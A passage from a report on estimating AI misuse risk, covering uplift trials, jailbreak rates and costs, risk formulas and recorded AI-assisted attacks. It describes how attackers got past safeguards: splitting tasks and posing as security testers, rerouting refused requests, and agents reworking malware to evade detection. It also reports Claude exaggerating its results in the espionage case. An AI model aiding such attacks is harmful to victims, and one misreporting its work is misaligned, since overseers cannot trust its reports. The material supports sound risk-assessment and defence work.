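The written trials tested work that a model can do almost entirely by itself, so a participant who copied a correct answer got full marks. In the laboratory, people also had to find the materials, carry out the steps, notice when something had gone wrong and describe it well enough to get useful advice. If some people fail at each stage for reasons the model can't affect, even a large improvement in the advice produces only a small increase in the share of people who succeed. For example, suppose good advice raises the share of people with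 a sound plan from 20% to 60%, and 10% of people with a sound plan succeed at the bench. The overall success rate triples from 2% to 6%, but a trial with 76 people in each group would very probably miss the difference.

Anthropic's trial also used a newer model than the laboratory trial, and its participants were more skilled, so they could make better use of the model's advice. Nobody can tell from the published scores how much each difference affected the results.

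How people use the models also matters. The laboratory participants had four hours of training, and many never used features that might have helped, such as uploading pictures. Yet those who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that the benefit may depend on prompting skills these novices hadn't developed. If so, the trial understated what a practised user could do. But the models may also have had little to offer on that task beyond basic instructions, in which case more practice wouldn't have helped.

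The laboratory trial probably overstated absolute success rates, because participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did the core tasks separately, some in simplified form. As with other simulations, it isn't clear whether these conditions made the measured uplift too high or too low.

The written trials are the relevant evidence when the main obstacle to causing harm is planning or knowledge, and they show substantial help from the models. When the main obstacle is laboratory work, the laboratory trial is more relevant, and it shows modest help at most from the models of 2025. An assessor who cites only one kind of trial can therefore make the same models look alarming or harmless.

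### Trials take longer than models last

The laboratory trial and its analysis took much longer than the days or few weeks a developer usually has to decide whether to release a model. Four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. Participants received GPT-5 on the 28th of the 39 days and Claude Opus 4.1 on the 35th, too late to affect most of their work. The paper came out in February 2026, six months after the last session, and the reanalysis came nine months after that. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote about its lessons in a post for METR.

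Righetti proposes separating trials from individual releases. Research groups would run a large trial about twice a year, and developers would keep using quick tests for each new model. The trials would show how quick-test scores relate to the help people get from a model. For example, a trial might find that a model scoring 60% on a set of troubleshooting questions gives novices no measurable help in the laboratory. A developer whose next model scores 62% would then have some reason to expect little uplift from it. If the next model scores 85%, the developer can't rely on the trial's result, because that score is outside the range the trial covered.

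This would be clearly better than guessing, but it would take a long time to learn how scores relate to uplift. Two trials a year would give only four data points after two years, each with a wide margin of error. Righetti also notes that models beat most biology tests within months, and a saturated test can't show which new models resemble those in the last trial.

Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a developer can reverse. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can tighten the filters if a trial later finds large uplift. A higher risk may be tolerable for a few months if misuse is unlikely. A company can't take back published weights, so it would need to run the trial before releasing them. Righetti also argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because filters take months to develop.

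Staff was scarcer than money in the laboratory trial. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions. Most of the cost is fixed, so testing another model in the same trial is fairly cheap. But four people worked on it for more than a year. Later trials should go faster as teams gain experience, though the reanalysis shows that someone still has to read hundreds of pages of conversations to find out where a model went wrong.

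The most serious gap is the lack of laboratory trials with experts, which would probably give earlier warning than trials with novices. Both laboratory trials described here recruited novices, while the experts in Anthropic's trial only wrote plans. Righetti says that studies of expert teams will be much harder to run, partly because experts are difficult to recruit. They can already do standard procedures, so a trial would have to give them something new, and success is harder to define when nobody knows the right answer. The work itself may also be dangerous, so it needs closer oversight. Righetti wants researchers to begin piloting designs now.

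### Comparing one model with another

It is also getting harder to find people willing to work without AI. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced software developers by 20% in early 2025, and it began a second experiment that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR no longer trusted the second experiment's results. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they might have to do some tasks without AI. If those who benefit most from AI stay away, the experiment will underestimate how much it helps. Cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50 may also have changed who took part, and developers who ran several AI agents at once couldn't reliably report how long each task had taken.

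Researchers can avoid this problem by giving everyone AI and randomly assigning people to different models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot of this design. Participants had eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, so the newer model made people about 1.8 times as fast.

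The pilot shows that researchers can quickly run a trial with 2026 models, at least when the task takes a day and a computer can measure the result. It doesn't show how much those models would help in a biology laboratory, where experiments take days and better advice doesn't make cells grow faster. Speed would also be a poor measure for novices, since most of them never finish. Counting the steps they complete, as Hong and colleagues did, would be a better measure.

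Comparing models with each other has the same weakness as measuring marginal risk against rival models, because it can't show how much AI helps in total, and small differences add up. If each of five successive models makes people 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the one before, the fifth makes them 3.7 times as likely as the original model did. No single increase would look alarming, and trials with 76 people in each group would probably miss every one. Researchers can guard against this by including the same old model in every trial, for as long as its developer keeps it available, and by keeping an internet-only group while they can still recruit one.

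## Turning test results into an estimate of risk

An uplift trial measures how much more often people succeed at a task with a model's help. To estimate risk, evaluators also need to know how many people try to cause the harm, what share of them get past the model's safeguards, and how much damage they do if they succeed. Evaluators multiply these quantities to get the expected annual harm, then subtract the harm expected without the model to get the model's marginal risk.

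### The formula

The harm that a model adds each year is

*N₁* × [*s* × *p₁* + (1 − *s*) × *p₀*] × *D* − *N₀* × *p₀* × *D*

*N₁* and *N₀* are the numbers of people who seriously try in a year with and without the model available. *s* is the chance that someone who wants the model's help gets past the safeguards. *p₁* and *p₀* are the chances that a person succeeds with and without the model's help, and *D* is the average damage from a success. The term (1 − *s*) × *p₀* covers people who fail to get past the safeguards and go ahead without the model. If the model doesn't change how many people try, the formula simplifies to *N* × *s* × (*p₁* − *p₀*) × *D*.

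Tests inform only two of these quantities. Uplift trials and capability tests help estimate *p₁* − *p₀*, though someone still has to judge how a result from a well-equipped laboratory carries over to a real attack. Tests of safeguards help estimate *s*. Past epidemics or network failures give some idea of *D*, and known plots give some idea of *N₀*. Estimating *N₁* relies almost entirely on judgement, because nobody can run a trial to find out how many more people would attempt mass murder if it looked easier.

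Few developers or researchers publish the whole calculation from test results to estimated risk. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* notes that hardly any published risk models explain how an AI model's cyber abilities would lead to harm.

### How often safeguards fail

A *jailbreak* is any technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Gray Swan tries jailbreaks on 54 models, asking for help with chemical and biological weapons, and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the rates for GPT-6.2 Astra were 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, they were 5.7% and 6.2%.

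An attacker can try again, so the single-attempt failure rate of 1.4% is the wrong value for *s*. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one break in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 50%. At Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 5.7%, it is about 95%. Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards are about four times as likely to fail on a single attempt, but only about twice as likely to fail at least once in 50 attempts.

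However, attempts are probably far from independent. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to the tested models, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. If every message had the same 2.8% chance, someone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of at least one break. Yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, produced any breaks, and they averaged 133 each. Many of the others may have sent only a few messages, but a minority probably found something that worked and used it repeatedly. *s* may therefore be close to 1 for a skilled attacker and well below the formula's 50% for an unskilled one.

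Bans limit repeated attempts, as detection does in a live network. If each failure carries a 2% chance of a permanent ban, the attacker's chance of succeeding within 50 attempts falls from about 50% to 34%. That chance rises again if the attacker can easily open another account, and falls further if the developer reports people to the police and this deters attackers.

A single jailbreak may yield only one useful answer, but a weapons project could need dozens. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore measures the cost of finding a *universal jailbreak*, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI safety, ran the same automated attacks on four models. For Grok 4.5, finding a universal jailbreak that worked in every domain cost $58, and finding one for cyber attacks alone cost $24.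 Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its method would cost more than $14,000.

These costs assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's software and makes little effort. For some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. FAR.AI also left out some known attacks, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what a particular criminal would pay. The hundredfold spread matters for the formula because attackers can choose which model to use. If a weakly protected model is nearly as capable as a better protected one, strengthening the safeguards on the better protected model reduces the harm done with it, but many attackers will switch to the weaker one.

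### Measuring safeguards in lost time

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) measure safeguards by how much time they add to an attack, rather than by a single probability. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Theirs concerns a fictional developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm without safeguards.

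The developer hires a *red team*, people who play the attacker, and gives them a list of harmful requests that represents what a real attacker would need. It records how many requests each person gets answered and how long this takes. When the developer would have banned someone, it tells them but lets them continue, so that the test isn't interrupted. It then adds the time a new account would have taken to get, which a second team measures.

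Clymer and colleagues then calculate the yearly risk as

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage per success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t* on the attempt, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep going. The integral averages the chance of success over patient and impatient attackers. The developer calculates *R* for a world with the safeguarded model and for one without the model, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

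For example, suppose an attacker needs 90 answers and would get three a day from a model without safeguards, so the work takes 30 days. If getting past the safeguards adds a total of 60 days, the attacker needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success. If 40% of attackers would persist for 30 days but only 5% for 90, the safeguards cut the number who finish the work to an eighth, even though a determined person can still defeat them.

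This model describes deterrence better than a break rate does, but it relies on expert opinion to estimate how long would-be mass murderers persist. It also treats the number of attempts as fixed, so it leaves out anyone who tries only because the AI model exists. Clymer and colleagues call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, but think a developer can make all of them cautious.

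The method also lets a developer estimate what would happen if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. In one simulation, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. A developer that could fix the problem or restrict access within a month would therefore act before the risk became unacceptable. That conclusion depends on the simulation's invented inputs, and it wouldn't hold for an attack that takes only a few days.

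Developers have not settled on either approach. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

### When the weights are public

If anyone can download a model's weights, *s* has to mean something else. The developer can't ban users, watch their requests or fix a weakness in copies that people already have. Removing safety training can be cheap, and one person can do it and share the result, so an evaluator should assume that serious attackers can get a version that doesn't refuse.

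The relevant quantity is then the share of attackers who can run the model. That share depends on their hardware, their technical skill and whether someone rents out access to an unrestricted copy, and it tends to rise as computing gets cheaper. The developer of a hosted model can cut *s* sharply after a bad month, but the added harm from public weights continues every year until better models or better defences make the old model irrelevant. A first-year figure therefore understates the total harm from public weights. The same applies to a hosted model once someone has stolen its weights.

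A developer of an open-weight model can still argue that the risk is low if the model lacks the dangerous ability or society is well protected against the harm. Clymer and colleagues point out that wider defences, such as using AI to find and fix software flaws, would make misuse less likely to succeed or less damaging.

### An invented example

Suppose evaluators want to estimate how many deaths a hosted model adds each year by helping novices cause an epidemic. All the values below are invented.

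| Input | Low | Middle | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who seriously try each year | 1 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Chance of getting past safeguards | 2% | 10% | 50% | 25 |
| Increase in the chance of success (percentage points) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 |
| Deaths per success | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million | 100 |
| **Added deaths per year** | **0.2** | **500** | **1.25 million** | **6.25 million** |

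With the middle values, the model causes one extra epidemic every 2,000 years on average. Such an epidemic kills a million people, so the average is 500 deaths a year, although nearly all years have none.

None of the inputs varies by more than a factor of 100, but the result varies by a factor of more than six million. That range exaggerates the uncertainty, because all four inputs are unlikely to be at their lowest or highest together. Evaluators usually deal with this by *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws a random value for each input, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose each input has a 90% chance of lying between its low and high values, the inputs are independent, and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The added deaths then have a 90% chance of lying between about 9 and 27,000 a year, which is still a factor of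 about 3,000.

The average of this distribution is about 9,000 deaths, roughly 18 times the middle estimate, because a few very bad combinations contribute most of the expected deaths. Multiplying the middle values together therefore gives a figure far below the expected harm. But the average depends heavily on the high values, for which there is the least evidence.

The increase in success and the deaths per success each account for about a third of the uncertainty on the logarithmic scale, and the other two inputs for about a sixth each. Even if an excellent uplift trial narrowed the range for the increase in success from hundredfold to fourfold, the 90% range for added deaths would shrink only to between about 18 and 14,000, because the trial doesn't measure the other three inputs.

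The example also assumes that the model doesn't change how many people try. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success without the model and a 0.2% chance with it, and the model's reputation doubles the number of people who try from 5 to 10. If everyone stopped by the safeguards goes ahead without the model, the added deaths rise from 500 to 6,000 a year. If the newcomers give up when the safeguards stop them, the added deaths rise to only 1,500. An assessment that holds the number of attempts fixed can therefore miss most of the added risk, and no test of the model would reveal the mistake.

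### A published estimate for bioterrorism

Luca Righetti used this approach in the GovAI report on bioterrorism. The report covers people acting alone or in very small groups who make a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti divides the population into about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others. For each group he estimates how many could make a virus, how many would evade the authorities, and how many would try in a given year. He then estimates the chance that an attack starts an epidemic and the number of deaths.

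Righetti estimates that, without advanced AI, the chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% a year (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and the expected deaths are 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000). Righetti then imagines an AI system that enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months, and helps them write a satisfactory plan of attack. With no new safeguards, the chance of an epidemic rises to about 1% a year (0.15% to 13%) and the expected deaths rise to 14,000 a year (1,200 to 305,000).

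In this scenario, the number of capable people rises about elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. He assumes that 0.3 in a million biologists with doctorates would try each year, compared with 0.06 in a million science and engineering graduates, even after AI has made the idea more attractive to those graduates.

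The estimate depends heavily on that guess about motivation. Righetti finds that raising the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year if nothing else changes. If instead the share who would try rises to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000. With both changes, they exceed 100,000. Most of the width of his ranges comes from uncertainty about how many biologists would try and how bad the worst epidemics could be.

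Six subject experts and five people with outstanding forecasting records reviewed the estimate and supplied their own. Their median for the AI scenario was 8,000 deaths a year, with a range of 550 to 250,000. The reviewers had read Righetti's figures and reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker support for the estimate than independent agreement would be. Even so, some of them gave 90% ranges for the same input that didn't overlap.

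The figure of 14,000 deaths depends on a much larger gain in laboratory success than Active Site's trial found, and it is not an estimate for any existing model.

### Borrowing from nuclear safety

Engineers call this kind of calculation *probabilistic risk assessment*. They identify the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each event and the severity of the outcome, and combine these estimates. For a nuclear power plant, for example, they estimate the probability that a pump fails, that its backup also fails, and that the core is then damaged. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) traces the method's rise to the Apollo space programme and proposes a version for AI.

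Engineers can measure how often a type of pump fails, but nobody can divide an AI model into parts with known failure rates, and a model may fail in ways its designers didn't anticipate. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore want assessors to place probabilities and severities in broad bands, such as a probability between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, and to write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A band is less useful than an exact figure when two options are close, but it doesn't require assessors to claim knowledge they lack.

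*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed application to cyber attacks so far. It covers nine scenarios, from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states. Each scenario combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage in dollars. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step of the attack, given that the attacker has completed the previous one.

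Murray and colleagues needed a way to connect these quantities to test scores. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, they asked nine cyber security experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular task from a hacking benchmark. The experts gave best guesses and ranges, discussed their disagreements and answered again. For the other eight scenarios, they used language models to play the part of experts, and one human expert checked the answers.

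In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. None of the four quantities was consistently the main reason. In some scenarios AI mostly increased the number of attacks, and in others it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging. Human experts disagreed far more about numbers and damage than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%.

The two scenarios in which AI seemed to reduce the damage show how fragile such results can be. The expected damage fell partly because the simulated experts thought current AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker. It also fell because of how they described their uncertainty. They gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimate without AI, and cutting off the long upper end of a range lowers its average.

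For the one scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts predicted larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, with the largest difference more than tenfold. If this difference holds for the other eight results, they are too low. One human expert also gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the figure for attacks without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting value. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

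### Many small estimates or one large one

Researchers disagree about whether to ask experts for dozens of narrow estimates or to describe the model to them and ask directly how much damage they expect it to cause in a year.

Narrow questions are easier to think about, and the experts who answer them are more likely to have the same attack in mind. If two experts' estimates of total damage differ tenfold, their answers to the narrow questions may show that they agree about the model's abilities and disagree only about how many criminals would use it. Evaluators can then look for evidence on that point.

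The objection is that someone else decides how to combine the experts' answers. An expert who agrees with every narrow estimate may still reject the total because the formula leaves out something important. For example, more criminals join in when attacks become very profitable, and companies spend more on defence when losses mount. Murray and colleagues treat defences as fixed, but acknowledge that defenders would respond. An expert who estimates the total directly can take such effects into account, but nobody else can check how they did so.

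Small errors can also build up. If an expert overestimates the chance of completing each of ten steps by 20%, the estimated chance of completing all ten is about six times too high. If the errors are equally likely to go either way, they partly cancel, and the final estimate is typically off by less than a factor of two. Breaking a question into parts therefore works well against random mistakes but badly against a bias that affects every estimate, such as a general belief that AI makes everything easier.

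It seems best to ask people for both the inputs and an overall estimate. In Righetti's survey, participants estimated each input, saw what those inputs implied, and then gave a final estimate that could differ from the formula's result. A large gap between the final estimate and the formula's result indicates that either an input is wrong or the formula is missing something. Evaluators should not automatically prefer the overall estimate, since people have little experience of judging very small probabilities.

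### How well experts forecast an uplift trial

The Active Site trial gave researchers an unusual chance to check expert judgement against a result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey of 77 people conducted before the trial's results came out. The respondents were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

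| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The figures are the percentages of novices who would complete all three core tasks. The typical forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, but AI made no measurable difference. Virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The groups were small enough that the differences between them could be due to chance. Still, an assessor who had estimated *p₁* and *p₀* from virologists' opinions would have greatly overestimated both.

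The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

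Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what they would think if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. That fivefold uplift raised their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%. The smaller increase in risk makes sense if the forecasters thought that novices with AI would cause only part of it. If a third of the risk came from them and grew fivefold, while the rest stayed the same, the total would rise by a factor of 2.3. Laboratory accidents and skilled attackers could account for the other two thirds.

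The second round of forecasts fell within a much narrower range. The trial's results may have settled some disagreements, but the forecasters had also seen each other's answers, and people often move towards a group's opinion whether or not it is right. The survey can't separate these effects, so agreement among forecasters is weak evidence that the risk is near 0.2%. Forecasters' accuracy in predicting the trial also had little connection with their views on outbreaks. The 15 most accurate had first put the chance at 0.18%, not far from the median for everyone.

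A year without an outbreak won't show who was right, since even someone who puts the chance at 1% would expect none. Researchers can check forecasts about trials much sooner. The same people predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030, so a new trial would show whether they have now become too cautious.

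### Are the numbers worth having?

Assessors who write down a number for each term have to reveal assumptions that a phrase like "moderate risk" would hide. Someone who thinks Righetti has overestimated the number of willing biologists can change that one input and see how the estimate changes. Numbers also let a developer make comparisons when it has no idea whether the total is 10 deaths or 10,000. In the invented example, halving the chance of getting past the safeguards halves the added deaths whatever the other inputs are, as long as attackers don't switch to another model.

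Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) argue that insurers already do something similar for terrorism, and they want a version for AI catastrophes. Each year the US Treasury describes a hypothetical attack in detail and requires most insurers that offer terrorism cover to estimate their losses from it. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malicious software. An earlier exercise involved an attack on nuclear power plants, and the estimated losses exceeded $240 billion in total. The programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

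In this exercise, insurers estimate how much an attack would cost, but not how likely it is. It would help estimate *D* and leave the other terms as uncertain as before. This is still useful because damage was one of the two widest inputs in the invented example, and the cost of a failed cloud provider doesn't depend much on whether the attackers used AI. Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe could spread further than the attacks insurers have studied. Insurers have also been wary. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes an industry that lacks data on both how often AI causes losses and how large they are.

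Critics of such estimates worry about false precision. A figure like 1.05% a year looks like a measurement, and readers may remember it after they have forgotten the range. Assessors can publish ranges or bands instead, but this doesn't help much if the range includes the developer's limit for acceptable risk. Suppose that limit is 1,000 added deaths a year. In the invented example, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above it, so the calculation doesn't settle whether the model is acceptable.

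Unlike equipment such as pumps, terrorists also adapt. If a government blocks one route, attackers may choose another, so the probability of each step depends on what defenders do. GovAI's report cites a long dispute over whether this kind of risk assessment suits terrorism, and notes that two analysts of nuclear terrorism, Bunn and Mueller, used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions. Assessors can recalculate when attackers change their methods, but they will usually learn about it late. Many specialists recommend combining rough numbers with a written account of how attackers might respond, which seems right for AI as well.

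The lack of a base rate is harder to overcome. Nobody can calculate how often lone attackers use AI to start epidemics, because there is no record of such attacks. Righetti instead uses historical data for parts of the estimate, such as the sizes of past epidemics and how often educated people commit mass violence. These data narrow some inputs considerably, but they don't help much in estimating how many people would attempt an attack once a model made success more likely, because that situation is new.

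Refusing to use numbers doesn't remove these problems. A company that releases a model has decided that the added risk is acceptable, and that decision depends on some view of how many people would misuse the model and how often they would succeed. An explicit estimate lets others challenge that view. But a single figure without its range and inputs deserves little trust, and an estimate that depends mainly on guesses about attackers' motives shouldn't be trusted more because its other inputs came from careful tests.

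## Comparing the estimate with harm that has occurred

An estimate of risk implies how often harm should happen, so evaluators can compare it with *realised harm*, meaning damage that has occurred and been recorded. As of late 2026, attackers have used AI agents to break into government bodies, companies and critical infrastructure, but nobody has publicly confirmed an AI-assisted biological attack. In its October predictions, the Belfer Center treated the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack as still to come.

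Published reports mix several kinds of event. *Confirmed harm* means that investigators have established both the damage and AI's part in it. An *attempt* is an attack that failed or was stopped. In a *near miss*, only luck or the last remaining protection prevented harm, as when a software maintainer refused an AI agent's malicious code during AISI's tests. Many other reports describe only an ability or suspicious behaviour. Evaluators overstate the harm if they add all of these together, but they discard most of the evidence if they count only confirmed harm.

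### The record for cyber attacks

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which attackers used its model Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers split the work into tasks that each looked legitimate, and told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack.

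Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, so most of the 30 count as attempts. Claude also exaggerated its results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its claims.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the method had spread from this one group to every class of attacker the company investigated. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malware, and to rebuild it until they no longer did. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters took over a terabyte of data from a technology provider. Another ShinyHunters affiliate stole data belonging to about 200 customers of a software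 company, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

In November, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the attackers' system watches for security updates to widely used software. It compares the code before and after each update to find the flaw that was fixed, then writes an attack and launches it at machines that may not have the update yet. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as the targets.

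Governments have also confirmed cases. Four of Switzerland's first five confirmed attacks with AI agents succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). India's national cyber security agency warned of AI-assisted attacks that had triggered unauthorised payments (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). Victims are much more likely to notice and investigate an intrusion that worked, so the Swiss cases don't show that 80% of AI attacks succeed.

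These are serious crimes, but none of the reports describes mass casualties or losses anywhere near the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's threshold.

The fullest public count is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a list of 289 reported attacks in which somebody stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. It has 5 attacks from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026 up to 17 November. The growth is partly because more people are now looking for such attacks. The list grades 146 cases as confirmed, and only 57 have reports from two or more independent publishers. It also includes voice-cloning frauds, which have little to do with what hacking tests measure.

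Both the number of cases and the kind of help AI gave have changed. AI carried out part of the attack itself in none of the 2024 cases, 16% of the 2025 cases and 45% of the 2026 cases. Greater attention alone would not obviously explain that increase, although security firms may prefer to publish the attacks in which AI did the most.

### The record for biology

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic said it knew of no other private company that had previously published such evidence from its own platform. In one case, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for work planned at a military research institute, which aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity. In another, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete application for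 research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. That project aimed to weaken a virus by deleting a gene, but the same knowledge could help someone keep or strengthen the gene's function.

None of the five cases is a confirmed harm, an attempted attack or a near miss. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and it doesn't take the cases as a sign of imminent attacks. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

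The cases are still useful for checking threat models. These users were trained scientists, some of them with state support, and they got around Anthropic's regional restrictions. A developer that had tested only whether its model helps novices would have learned little about users like these. But the cases come from one company, and other developers' silence may mean that they found nothing, didn't look or chose not to publish.

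### Why ability can run ahead of harm

A model may pass a test of a dangerous ability years before anyone uses it to cause harm, and perhaps no one ever will. The delay or absence of harm could have several causes, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What we would expect to observe |
|---|---|
| Few people want to cause the harm | Attacks that are already easy without AI stay rare too |
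| Another step stops them | Failed attempts end at the same step, such as growing a pathogen, despite good AI advice |
| Safeguards work | Attackers use weaker models, and harm jumps after a leak or a new jailbreak |
| Defenders use the same models | Attempts rise but a smaller share succeed |
| Attackers adopt AI slowly | Harm keeps rising for a time even if models stop improving |
| Nobody detects the AI's part | Later investigations find AI in old cases, or total losses rise without explanation |
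| The tests overstate ability | Attackers with the same model fail at tasks it passed in tests |

Motive probably explains much of the difference between the two domains. Criminals can sell stolen data or demand a ransom for it, so many people already wanted to steal data before AI agents could do it for them. Very few people want to start an epidemic. Motive also limits the damage from cyber crime. The criminals who broke into an energy company claimed they could control the current of car chargers in customers' homes, but they made their money from extortion and would have earned nothing from sabotage.

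Some evidence suggests that safeguards matter. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and its filters limited a researcher working on bird flu to two much weaker models. However, a platform used by the chikungunya researchers sent another company's model the requests that Claude would refuse, so Anthropic couldn't observe them.

The evidence on defenders is mixed. Epoch AI's count of recorded vulnerabilities suggests that they are finding and fixing many more flaws. But Google counted 22 *zero-days* (flaws unknown to the software's maker) that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from a monthly average of about 11 earlier in the year and 8 in 2025. If the average were still 11 and these exploited flaws occurred independently, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 450 months. However, they may come in clusters, and better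 detection would also raise the count.

Slow adoption explains less of the gap between estimated and actual harm than it used to, at least in cyber crime. Lone criminals and political activists adopted the method in Anthropic's 2025 case in less than a year, helped by attack software that anyone can download. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that one criminal's system of agents took thousands of passwords and other credentials in that time.

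Poor detection is the hardest explanation to rule out. Developers can't see how criminals use models that they run on their own computers, and the system Google described relied partly on such models. Even when a victim notices an attack, establishing what the AI did can take months. Investigators were still examining a suspected AI agent's intrusion at a Spanish company when *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described it in September.

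Some tests probably overstate how much a model helps attackers. After the makers of PHP, a widely used programming language, fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed attacks on those flaws appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written many of them. A test that counts only the best of many attempts would leave out failures like these.

### A gap that researchers have measured

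Persuasion is a rare case in which researchers measured both an ability and its practical effect in the same group of people. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these people then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

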